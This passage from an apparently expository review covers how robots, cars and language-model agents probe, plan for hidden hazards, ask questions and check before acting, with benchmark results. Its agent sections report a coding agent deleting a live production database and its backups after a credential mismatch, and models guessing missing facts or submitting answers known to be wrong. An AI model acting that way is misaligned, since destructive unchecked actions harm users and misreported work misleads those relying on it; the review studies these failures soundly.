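J_probe and J_backup are the predicted costs of the two plans over the same period, and B is a budget for probing. The 2025 version instead capped the cost of the whole mission. Among the accepted probes, the program picks the one with the highest score,

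e^(−λT) × expected narrowing of the range

where T is the length of the probe and λ controls how strongly the program prefers early information. If no probe passes, the robot follows the backup plan.

Suppose the warehouse robot can brake at between 1 and 4 m/s², depending on the floor. At blind corners it may have only half a metre to stop, so its backup plan is to creep at 1 m/s, which is slow enough to stop in time even on ice. On an open stretch, it could probe by speeding up to 2 m/s and braking hard. At worst it would slide 2 m. The program therefore accepts the probe if the robot will have 3 m of clear floor when it brakes, and rejects it if there will be only 1.5 m, even though the robot would need only 0.5 m on a dry floor. If each probe takes a second longer than creeping and the budget is 5 seconds, the robot can make at most five.

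If the robot stops in 0.67 m, it is braking at about 3 m/s². Allowing for measurement error, the range might shrink to 2.5–3.5 m/s², and the robot can then take blind corners at about 1.6 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

Naveed and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a drone with unknown air drag and a racing car with unknown tyre grip. The table gives the time each took to finish.

| Test | No learning | Learning without probing | Reward for information | Gatekeeper |
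|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, course 1 | 18.7 s | 10.8 s | 14.0 s | 10.0 s |
| Drone, course 2 | 16.0 s | 11.8 s | 12.0 s | 11.6 s |
| Drone, course 3 | 15.9 s | 11.7 s | 11.9 s | 11.5 s |
| Racing lap | 244.9 s | 77.1 s | 77.9 s | 76.4 s |

Most of the improvement came from learning during ordinary driving or flying, which Bar-Shalom and Tse called accidental learning. Deliberate probing saved a further 8% on the first drone course and about 1% in the other tests. The gatekeeper still did better than adding a reward for information to the car's objective. With that reward, the car spent at least 71 seconds of its lap on informative manoeuvres, compared with 10.5 seconds with the gatekeeper, and finished later. The gatekeeper never used more than about a twelfth of its budget, so the tests don't show how well the budget rule works when money or time is short.

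The drone's safety check covers every drag value in the range. The racing car has no backup plan that is safe by construction, so the program simulates each plan 1,000 times with random grip and disturbances, then calculates an upper limit on the chance of failure. One probe failed in 22 of its simulations, which gave a limit of 4.1%, so the program would accept it at a tolerance of 5% but not at 1%.

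In a test on a slippery track, the car stayed within its tyre-force limit for eight seconds at a tolerance of 1% but exceeded it at 5% and 10%. One reason may be that the true grip was the lowest value still in the range, while the simulations drew values evenly from all of it. The failure rate can be low on average but much higher at the slippery end. The guarantee also covers only one round of planning at a time, so it sets no limit on failures over a whole lap.

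Both versions of the method assume that the unknown quantity stays constant and that the robot measures its own position and speed perfectly. A warehouse with one wet aisle breaks the first assumption, because a successful braking test in a dry aisle doesn't show that the robot will brake as well in the next aisle.

### Preparing for a car that may not be there

A car approaching the top of a hill has no braking test that would reveal a stopped vehicle on the other side. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, have it plan for an empty road while keeping a safe response to a hidden vehicle. Their planner chooses the policy that

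minimises the cost if no hidden vehicle appears,

subject to avoiding a collision with any vehicle that could be hidden there.

Every 0.2 seconds, the planner builds a tree of possible speeds for the next five seconds, in five stages. At each stage, it keeps only the branches that meet two conditions. The "hope" condition is that the branch avoids all the traffic the car can see, assuming that traffic behaves as predicted. The "prepare" condition is that the car could still brake to a stop from the end of the stage without hitting anything that might emerge. The planner extends the surviving branches and follows the one that best combines a smooth ride with staying close to the desired speed.

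The calculation doesn't include the likelihood of a hidden vehicle, so the car prepares as carefully for a one-in-a-million obstruction as for one with even odds, provided the obstruction is physically possible and obeys the assumed traffic rules. This is caution in the earlier sense, but it is more flexible than driving slowly everywhere, because the planner accounts for the car seeing more of the road later and being able to speed up if it is clear.

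Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crest at 14 m/s, with a desired speed of 15 m/s. Its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m at the crest. The car can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. It needs 25.5 m to stop from 15 m/s, so it has to slow to about 11.3 m/s to be able to stop within 15 m.

They compared three versions of the planner. The first considered only visible traffic, kept its speed and could not stop in time for a stationary car behind the crest. The second added a safety filter, a layer that checks each plan and replaces it with emergency braking if the plan leaves no safe way out. The filter did nothing for the first two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a car ahead. If the road was clear, the car accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The third, the contingency planner, slowed down earlier and needed no emergency braking.

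Both the filter and the contingency planner could stop for the hidden car, but the contingency planner gave a smoother ride. The filter checks only the plan it receives, and the planner that produces those plans has no information about when the filter will intervene, so that planner keeps proposing 15 m/s until the last safe moment. The contingency planner applies the same test to later stages of its own plan, so it detects several seconds ahead that the fast branches will fail. A filter is still useful for a neural-network policy that can't search a tree of plans, because the filter needs only the policy's output.

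The evidence comes from a simulation of one road, on which the car could change only its speed. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, and they graph its speed but don't report how much time their planner saved. They suggest extending the planner to steering. A planner that could steer might also probe by moving out a little to see round a van, because a better view would let it go faster.

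### Predicting how many steps remain

Checking every possible future takes a lot of computation. It takes less to train a network to estimate how close the agent is to trouble and give the policy that estimate as an extra input. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tests this for driving. Its "steps-to-cost" network predicts how many steps remain before the car collides or leaves the road, giving a probability for each time interval.

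The training labels come from the agent's own drives. After each drive, the program counts the steps from each moment to the violation that followed it. If a car hits something at step 50 and the intervals are ten steps long, step 45 gets the label "0 to 9 steps" and step 22 gets "20 to 29". Moments with no violation in the near future go into the last interval. The policy then receives the network's prediction along with its usual observations.

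The table shows the results of Keswani and Bhattacharyya adding this input to five reinforcement-learning algorithms already designed to limit violations. Each algorithm trained and drove in simulations based on two sets of real traffic recordings. Colliding or leaving the road adds 2 to the cost, and success means reaching the destination.

| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: success |
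|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

The cost fell in seven of the ten comparisons, but on nuPlan it more than doubled for two algorithms. Only P3O improved on all four measures. A designer would therefore have to test whether the extra input makes the car safer with their particular algorithm and type of traffic.

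These results also don't show whether the warning came early enough to count as anticipation. The network has no information that the policy lacks. It can still help with hidden hazards if, for example, driving fast past parked vans has often ended in a collision, because it can then learn to associate vans with collisions. But a policy that learns to slow down for vans has fewer such collisions, and as new drives fill the training data, the network may learn that vans are harmless. The prediction also takes 52 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 10 m/s travels about half a metre.

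### Deciding when to stop and plan

An agent can also use its uncertainty to decide how long to think. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained an agent to choose between a slower planner and a quick network, which they call "reactive" because it picks each action without planning.

Each action takes one unit of time, and planning takes another half unit for every step planned. A ten-step plan therefore takes 5 units to compute and 10 to carry out. The quick network is a group of four networks that learned from the planner on half of the training layouts, so it does badly on many of the other layouts. The switching policy takes as input the uncertainty of these networks, the distance to the goal and its own last choice, along with a short history of all three. It is trained by reinforcement learning to reach the goal as soon as possible.

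The table gives the average time per task, including planning, and the share of the switching agent's decisions that went to the quick network.

| Task | Switching | Quick network only | Best fixed plan length | Quick decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
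| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

Switching helped most with the robot arm and with pushing boxes, where one bad push can permanently trap a box in a corner. Without the uncertainty score, the average time for pushing boxes tripled to 73.9. When Labiosa and Hanna added random disturbances to the actions, the average share of quick decisions across the tasks rose from about 45% to 70%. The agent follows each plan to the end without looking again, so errors build up over a long plan.

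In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the agent eventually stopped planning and relied on the quick network's decisions instead. It could do this only because the network had kept learning from the planner's actions.

It is harder to say what this means for an agent in danger. The world stands still while Labiosa and Hanna's agent plans, so the agent can't miss its last chance to act safely by planning for too long. A moving car would need a safe fallback to cover its planning time. The planner also has a perfect model of the world, so planning makes up for a poorly trained network, not for missing information. The uncertainty score rises when a scene is unfamiliar, but a street full of parked vans may be entirely familiar, so the four networks could agree on driving past at full speed.

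### How much speed safety takes away

The main objection to these methods is that they make agents slow or passive. The racing car without learning was slow, but most of its delay came from uncertainty that never shrank. Naveed and colleagues did not race a car without safety checks for comparison, so the remaining loss of speed is unknown.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya's results don't show a general slowdown either. Their driving reward, which is mainly for progress along the route, rose in five of the ten comparisons and fell in the other five.

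Pessimistic planning can make an agent perform worse on familiar cases. In the third task of *Learning to Be Cautious*, where the agent could ask for help, planning for the most pessimistic of twenty networks led it to name only 84% of familiar digits correctly and ask for help with another 10%. An agent that planned for the average network named 99% correctly. Planning for the worst five of ten networks also kept accuracy at 99%, but made the agent less cautious about clothing, which was unfamiliar. The designer has to choose between these settings, and can't tell from performance on familiar cases whether the milder one will fail on unfamiliar ones.

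An agent that must always be able to stop will inevitably lose some time. Driving over a 100 m crest at 11.3 m/s instead of 15 m/s adds only about two seconds. A planner that speeds up again afterwards loses much less time than OnCue's slow planner, but on a street with a van every 20 m, the two planners might drive at much the same speed.

Passivity is harder to fix when no safe probe exists. If the warehouse robot's route never has 2 m of clear floor, the gatekeeper will reject every braking test at 2 m/s and the robot will keep taking corners slowly. A gentler test may pass but reveal less about the grip. Somebody could mark a test strip beside the charging station, or tell the robot that the floor is dry.

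## Language-model agents that ask and check before acting

An agent built on a language model can reduce its uncertainty by reading files, running tests, querying a database or asking its user. Reading a file takes a fraction of a second and disturbs nobody, so it is often worth doing even when trouble is unlikely. Asking the user may hold up the work for hours and takes some of their attention.

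### The last safe moment in a deletion

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete all the orders in a test database. The agent finds a database address in a configuration file, connects and prepares to delete. If somebody has left the live database's address in that file, the agent is about to delete real customers' orders.

The last safe moment to check depends on how the agent deletes the orders. Many databases let a program group commands into a transaction, which becomes permanent only when the program commits it. If an agent expects to delete 200 orders but finds that it has deleted 48,000, it can still undo the deletion before committing the transaction, so the last safe moment is just before the commit. If the command takes effect immediately, the last safe moment is just before the agent sends it. A nightly backup can restore deleted orders later, but not those placed since the last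 backup.

Before deleting the database, the agent can look at its address for a word such as "test", look for orders placed in the last few minutes, or ask the user. If there is a 2% chance that the database is live, and deleting it would lose the equivalent of 5,000 minutes of work, then deleting without checking has an expected loss of 100 minutes. Asking a question that takes 10 minutes is therefore worthwhile.

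Reading the address first is even better. Suppose all test databases and one in twenty live databases have addresses that look like test addresses. Finding such an address then lowers the chance that the database is live to about 0.1%. The expected loss from deleting it falls to about 5 minutes, which is less time than asking would take, so the agent should delete without asking. Any other address means the database is live, so the agent should stop.

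### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

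Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, as writing that a single call to Railway deleted the database and all its volume-level backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. Computing reports that months of data were lost, but a second article in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the incident ended well thanks to Railway, so the loss may not have been permanent.

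Nobody could realistically have stepped in during those nine seconds, but the credential problem came before the deletion. It showed that something about the system was not as the agent expected, though it didn't reveal that the volume held live data. The agent could have checked what the volume contained, or stopped and asked.

When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had skipped basic checks, assumed the wrong environment and guessed, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible but false explanation of its mistake. TechSpot also notes that the agent had access to the live system. If its credentials had let it change only the staging environment, the same guess would have been harmless.

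Three months later, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake. It took a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (the headline quotes the AI admitting that it had destroyed the database). Two incidents can't show how often agents skip such checks, since news outlets don't report deletions that go well.

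### Checking every command automatically

A designer can also have a separate program check an agent's commands before they run. *Look Before You Leap: Pre-Action Verification for LLM Agents* (Althoubi, 2026) tested such a checker on 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. A version that could decline to judge when unsure caught the same share of invalid commands, with a false-alarm rate of 7.0%.

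The number of false alarms per real catch depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If 1% of its commands are invalid, 10,000 commands will contain 100 bad ones. At the 10.0% false-alarm rate, the checker catches 96 of these and raises 990 false alarms. If every alarm went to a person, that person would probably soon start approving the flagged commands without reading them. It is better to send most alarms back to the agent, which can correct the command or look again.

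Such a checker works well for mistakes that are visible in the command itself. But a command to delete the live database can be valid, so to catch that mistake the checker would also need information about which database the user meant.

### Finding the missing fact

Sometimes the information an agent needs isn't in any file, and it has to work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many are left. The model has to choose the useful question from a list, in this case how many eggs she had at the start.

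The best models of the time did well on school mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 91% of the word problems and 98% of the same kind of problem written as equations, but on only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning problems about stacking blocks. The correct choices could be found, since a simple search program that worked backward from the goal for up to ten steps chose correctly on 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems.

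A model that can solve a problem may still fail to ask the right question when a fact is missing. Li and colleagues found that, with one fact missing, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the right question for only 54% of the planning problems it could solve when it had all the facts. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the test provides little evidence of whether they would notice in the middle of a task that something is missing, which is a harder part of real work.

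### Noticing that something is missing

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a set of 300 tasks around that problem, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. In each task, they removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary facts. For example, a query might have to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which gave the missing fact if the question was specific enough and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

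The table gives the results for database queries. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
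| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The two GPT models usually filled the gaps with confident guesses. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task, but nearly two thirds of them were useless. Claude sometimes detected a problem but didn't solve it. In 8 of 20 of its failures that involved pursuing the wrong goal or inventing facts, it submitted an answer despite having clear evidence that the answer was wrong. None of the four models solved more than 9.4% of the software engineering tasks when it had to ask.

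Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking at 79.67%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33%, with GPT-5.3 Codex last at 4.33%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher in this ranking than in the original paper, so scores from the two aren't comparable. The ranking also doesn't show why newer models improved. They may be better at judging when to ask, or their developers may have trained them on similar tasks, since 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks are public.

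An agent can also ask too early, because most gaps become noticeable only after some investigation. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task but not explore the database, the share of missing facts it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A good question therefore comes before the last safe moment, but often after a good deal of reading.

Recent prompts for coding agents tell them, to different degrees, to ask and check before acting. *ClarEval* (2026) tells its agent to analyse the instruction, ask if something is unclear and not guess. *SWE-Clar* (2026) also tells its agent to inspect the existing code first, ask about one decision at a time and avoid opening with a general questionnaire. Its prompt warns that what the code does now is "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants. But instructions alone may not be enough, since the agents in Scale Labs' ranking are all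 told to ask when they can't find something out, and many still fail to.

### Rewarding useful questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that uncovered a missing fact and a penalty of 0.1 for each useless or repeated one. At the end, it received a reward equal to the share of missing facts it had uncovered.

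These numbers determine how sure the agent should be before it asks. In a task with four missing facts, a useful question earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total. Asking pays if the chance p of a useful answer satisfies

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

which means any chance above about 15%. If the designer raised the penalty to 0.3, the threshold would rise to about 35%. The first setting suits a user who would rather answer several pointless questions than find a wrong guess in the finished work, and the second suits one who is hard to reach.

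After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more useful questions, uncovered more of the missing facts and solved more tasks. Training on either database queries or software engineering also helped with the other. The tests used only 30 new tasks of each kind, so each task accounted for more than three percentage points of the success rate.

This reward doesn't depend on when the agent asks, as long as it asks before the end. An agent that asks after an hour of work on a wrong assumption gets the same reward as one that asks before starting. That is tolerable when a late answer only means rewriting code. For an agent that deletes databases, a designer would have to withhold the reward for any question asked after the agent commits a deletion.

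### Rewarding questions by what they make possible

Ideally, the reward for a question would be how much it improves the finished work. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) considered this reward for CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions before a separate agent tries to fix a software bug. They rejected it because every trial would require a full run of the coding agent, up to 30 steps long, and the result would not show which question had helped.

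They instead estimated beforehand how much different kinds of information would help. They removed details from bug reports and ran the coding agent on 700 of the incomplete versions, and its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages seemed to matter most, although the margins of error for the different kinds of detail overlapped.

The training reward is the average of four scores, which a language model assigns in order:

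1. Are the answers missing from the bug report?
2. Are the questions specific to this bug and different from each other?
3. Could the user answer them?
4. Do they ask for the kinds of information that help most?

A set of questions that does badly on one score gets no reward and is not scored further. The order matters because a question that the report already answers is very easy for the user to answer, so it would otherwise do well on the third score.

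The table shows how often the coding agent then fixed the bug in 250 new cases. GPT-5 played the user, with access to the full report.

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the third score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, so the main difference between them is how many questions they asked. Per hundred bugs, CLARITI fixed an extra 14.4 by asking 300 questions, or about 21 questions per extra bug fixed. GPT-5 needed about 39. If answering a question takes the user two minutes, CLARITI is worth using when fixing a bug saves more than 42 minutes, and GPT-5 when it saves more than 77.

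Without the third score, the model asked nearly as many questions, but they hardly helped. Unanswerable questions waste the user's time, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues think they also fill the coding agent's input with useless text. For one bug, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI made the better choice and asked none.

CLARITI asks all its questions before the coding agent starts, so it can't ask about anything the agent discovers later. Real users may also know less or more than the full report contains.

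### Training an agent when to act

In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) trained an agent directly on when to act. The agent follows a conversation between a professional and a client, such as a support call, and proposes actions in the company's software before anyone requests them. At each turn, it lists possible actions and marks some as ready.

There is rarely a single right moment to act, so Ding and colleagues had another language model read each whole conversation, including the later turns, and mark a window of turns in which each action would be appropriate. They then used three measures of timing:

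- **Proactive timing:** the share of proposed actions that come no later than the end of their window.
- **Fault trigger rate:** the share of actions marked ready that fall outside the window.
- **Ready action rate:** the share of proposed actions that the agent marks as ready. A low rate suggests hesitation.

Suppose the window for changing a customer's address runs from turn 8 to turn 12. An agent that marks the change as ready at turn 6 does well on the first measure and badly on the second. One that marks it as ready at turn 14 does badly on both. A designer therefore needs both measures to tell an agent that acts too early from one that acts too late.

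Part of the training reward measures how well the agent's actions match the reference actions, and the other part comes from a language model that judges timing against written criteria. In the mixed version, the weight on timing rises from 0 to 0.3 during training. The table shows results for customer-support conversations.

| Agent | Proactive timing | Fault trigger rate | Ready action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
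| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 16.4% | 1.7% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, with reasoning | 18.4% | 3.1% | 27.9% |
| ProActor, timing reward only | 23.5% | 7.1% | 54.6% |
| ProActor, mixed reward | 25.2% | 10.9% | 52.1% |

Both trained versions of the same Qwen model acted in time more often but also produced more false triggers. Ding and colleagues found that putting more weight on timing made proactive timing and false triggers rise faster during training, while the match with the reference actions improved more slowly. They also found that asking untrained models to reason before answering generally made their timing worse, by about 10%.

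The trained models did not always beat a good model without this training. On conversations about home loans, the mixed version came fourth in the paper's combined ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first, with better proactive timing (7.6% against 5.0%) and almost no false triggers.

ProActor's windows mark when an action would be useful, not when waiting becomes dangerous. A false trigger in these tests only produced a proposal that a person could refuse. Ding and colleagues recommend asking for explicit consent before any irreversible action. The weight on timing could therefore be fairly high for preparing a loan application and much lower for submitting it.

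### Working while the user is away

An agent can avoid some interruptions by gathering information between the user's messages. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents ProAct, a system that does this. After each reply, ProAct predicts what the user may need next and scores each prediction from 0 to 100 on relevance, timeliness, how much the system still has to find out, and how much the answer would add to its memory. If the average is at least 60, it looks for the answer.

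Hu and colleagues tested it in 200 simulated conversations, each with a list of facts the user would need. The table compares it with an assistant that only responds and one that searches between messages without predicting anything.

| Assistant | Turns to cover all essential needs | Questions the user had to ask | Predictable needs met in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only responds | 8.11 | 9.14 | 0% |
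| Searches without predicting | 8.04 | 9.04 | 0% |
| ProAct | 6.91 | 8.08 | 43% |

Searching without a prediction reduced the number of turns by less than 1%, although it used about 70,000 extra tokens (pieces of text that the model processes) per conversation, compared with about 112,000 for ProAct. Allowing ProAct more searches helped it anticipate more needs but did not steadily reduce the number of turns.

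Anticipation made some conversations worse. In one about deciding which museum objects to conserve first, the assistant that only responded covered all 14 of the user's needs, while ProAct covered 7, even though it met 30% of the predictable ones in advance. Hu and colleagues suggest that the information ProAct volunteered changed the course of the conversation or took up room that the main answers needed. On average, conversations with ProAct took longer in three of the 40 subject areas and showed no change in two.

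One contributor may be the rule for deciding when to interrupt. ProAct estimates the value of a finding and the cost of interrupting, each on a scale of 0 to 100, and calculates

value − cost + 50

It notifies the user if the result is above 40, so it can interrupt with something whose estimated value is up to 10 points less than the cost. Raising the threshold to 50 would prevent this, though Hu and colleagues did not test that threshold.

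Findings below the threshold stay in memory until they are useful, which suits safety checks. While the user is away, the agent that has to clear the test database could find out which addresses belong to live systems without interrupting anyone. It should still reread the address just before deleting anything, because somebody may have changed the configuration file.

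## Measuring whether an agent anticipates

An agent that rereads a database's address before deleting anything and an agent that guesses correctly both delete the right database, so the result doesn't show which one checked. Collision counts have the same limitation in driving. A car may pass a parked van safely because it slowed down in advance, because it reacted quickly, because it always drives slowly, or because the child behind the van stepped out a second later than usual.

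In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a learned driving policy never hit a simulated pedestrian who appeared suddenly. But it drove nearly the same path whether the pedestrian appeared early or late, and it did worse when the pedestrian stopped or hesitated. A simple slowing rule hit 86.7% of the pedestrians who appeared suddenly but only 10.8% of those who stopped suddenly.

Luo and colleagues tested a more extreme case, a camera-based planner called LAW that had almost stopped driving. Before they retrained it, its plans avoided the pedestrian in 96.7% of checks and got a perfect score for slowing before the parked vehicle. When there was no pedestrian, it planned to cover only 11% of the distance the expert covered.

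### Setting up a test

To test for anticipation, a researcher has to look at what the agent does before exposure, and compare it with what the agent does where nothing could be hiding. One way to do this is to:

1. Choose a hazard and a place that could hide it, such as a child behind a parked van.
2. Fix the moment of exposure.
3. Calculate the last safe moment from the time or distance the agent needs to avoid the harm.
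4. Build a matched scene that differs only in having nowhere for the hazard to hide.
5. Decide which looks, questions and changes of speed will count.
6. Run the agent in both scenes and record what it does before the exposure.

Suppose the child would step out when a car travelling at 10 m/s is 5 m away. If the car takes half a second to respond and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 11.25 m to stop. The last safe moment therefore comes about 0.6 seconds before the child would step out. After that, the car can only reduce the force of the collision.

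The child can be absent from most runs, because the car should behave the same before the exposure whether or not the child is there. Leaving the child out also stops an agent with a memory from learning that every van in the test hides somebody.

The same steps work for the agent that deletes test databases. The last safe moment comes just before it commits the deletion, and the exposure comes later, when somebody notices that real orders are missing. In the matched task, the agent deletes a temporary database that it created a minute earlier, so it can't be the live one. An agent with good judgement would check much more often in the original task than in the matched one.

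### How researchers test human drivers

Road-safety researchers have used similar tests for about twenty years. They call a hazard that has not yet appeared a latent hazard. In *Effects of Inaccurate Gaze Behavior on Young Drivers' Hazard Anticipation*, Yahoodik, Hatfield and colleagues define two areas for each latent hazard. The target zone is where the hazard could appear, and the launch zone is the stretch of road where the driver should start looking for it. A driver anticipates the hazard by looking at the target zone while driving through the launch zone.

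In a typical scene, a truck has stopped just before a crosswalk and hides anyone crossing in front of it. The driver should look to the right, past the front of the truck. No pedestrian ever steps out, because the researchers don't want to make the drivers unusually watchful.

In 2006 Donald Fisher, Alexander Pollatsek, Anuj Pradhan and a colleague used such scenes to test a training program for new drivers. The program runs on an ordinary computer and takes less than an hour. Learners mark the places on a road where something could be hiding, and when they miss one, the program shows a view from above with an explanation of the danger. Twenty-four high-school students, half of whom had taken the training, then drove in a simulator while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

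*Long-Term Effects of Hazard Anticipation Training on Novice Drivers* (Taylor, Masserang and colleagues) reports the results of that study and two later ones, and adds its own test on a 13-mile route through a Massachusetts town. The table gives the share of latent hazards the drivers anticipated.

| Test | Trained | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, straight after training (2006) | 52.1% | 28.1% |
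| Simulator, up to a week later (2006) | 57.7% | 35.4% |
| Road, straight after training (2009) | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| Massachusetts route, straight after training | 65.8% | 47.3% |
| Same route and drivers, about eight months later | 61.9% | 37.7% |

Yahoodik (2020) also tested 41 young drivers in a simulator and found that trained drivers still anticipated more hazards when other pedestrians started moving at the same time as a distraction. But the training didn't bring new drivers up to the level of experienced ones, who anticipated 81.6% of the hazards on the Massachusetts route.

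A trained driver might score higher simply by looking around more. To check this, Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher, in *Comparison of Trained and Untrained Novice Drivers' Gaze Behavior*, compared how often 22 of the 24 students looked right in risky scenes, where they should, and on ordinary stretches of road, where they had no particular reason to. The trained drivers looked right in 57.4% of the risky scenes and on 24.7% of the ordinary stretches, a difference of 32.7 percentage points. The untrained drivers looked right in 37.1% of the risky scenes and on 18.2% of the ordinary stretches, a difference of 18.9 points.

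Both groups therefore looked more where a hazard could be hiding. Training seems to have made drivers more selective about where they looked, but with so few drivers, a gap as large as that between 32.7 and 18.9 would appear by chance about one time in five. There is much stronger evidence that training made drivers look more often in the right places.

### What a look can and can't show

A driver can look at a hazard without noticing it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a review, describes "looked but failed to see" errors, in which a driver looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it anyway. Counting looks can also miss hazards that the driver notices out of the corner of the eye.

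Measured anticipation also depends on what raters count as a look. Yamani, Biçaksiz and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of a Gaze-Based Training Intervention*, added a video of an expert's eye movements to the training program. Drivers who watched it after the training anticipated 85% of hazards, compared with 61% for drivers who had only the training. When Yahoodik and colleagues had new raters score the same recordings, the figures were 77% and 60%, and there was no longer evidence that the video helped. Each group had 12 drivers and four hazards, so scoring roughly four looks differently was enough to change the result.

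It is easier to log where a robot's camera points or which files a software agent opens. But the tester still has to decide what counts as looking. For example, if a van is at the edge of the picture for half a second, the tester has to decide whether that counts as looking at it. The tester should set these rules before seeing the results.

It is also hard to show that looking prevents crashes. Yamani and colleagues cite a study that followed about 2,500 drivers who had taken the training program and 2,500 who had taken a placebo course. The trained men had fewer crashes, but the trained women did not.

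### What to measure

Looks alone are ambiguous, so a test should record several things. He and Donmez (2020) studied 32 drivers in a simulator and found that the experienced ones looked at cues and acted early more often. For an artificial agent, five measures cover most of what a tester needs to know.

The simplest measure of anticipation is the share of runs in which the agent looks at the target zone, where the hazard could appear, or asks about the hazard before being exposed to it. The launch zone, the window in which a look counts as anticipatory, should end at the last safe moment, because a later look can't prevent the harm.

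Lead time is the time between the agent's first useful look, question or change of speed and the last safe moment. If the delivery robot has to call the porter by step 5 to meet its deadline, a call at step 2 has a lead time of three steps. A call at step 8 has a lead time of minus three steps, even though it comes before the robot reaches the door.

Researchers often measure time before the crash instead, which can be misleading. In *A Gaze Data-based Comparative Study to Build a Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Karim and Qin recorded the eye movements of six people watching dashcam videos. On average, the viewers first looked at a road user involved in a crash 2.61 seconds before it happened. Suppose a car is heading towards a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, with the same brakes and half-second delay as before. The last safe moment is about 1.1 seconds before impact, so that look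 would have a lead of 1.5 seconds. At 20 m/s the lead would be only 0.9 seconds. The viewers were also noticing road users who were already visible, not anticipating hidden ones.

A third measure is the share of the relevant uncertainty that the agent has removed by the last safe moment. If H is the entropy of the belief about the fact that matters, this share is

1 − H(at the last safe moment) / H(at the start)

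The robot that reads a status panel with 90% accuracy, starting from even odds, removes 53% of its uncertainty about the lock. The measure must be averaged over many runs because a single reading can increase uncertainty. If the door is locked only 10% of the time and the panel shows "locked", the odds become even and the robot is less certain than before. On average, reading the panel still removes 45% of the uncertainty for this door.

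Most neural-network agents don't store an explicit belief, but a tester can calculate what an ideal observer would believe about a fact after seeing what the agent saw. This measures the information the agent collected. To measure how much of that information the agent kept, the tester can train a separate predictor to recover the fact from the agent's memory.

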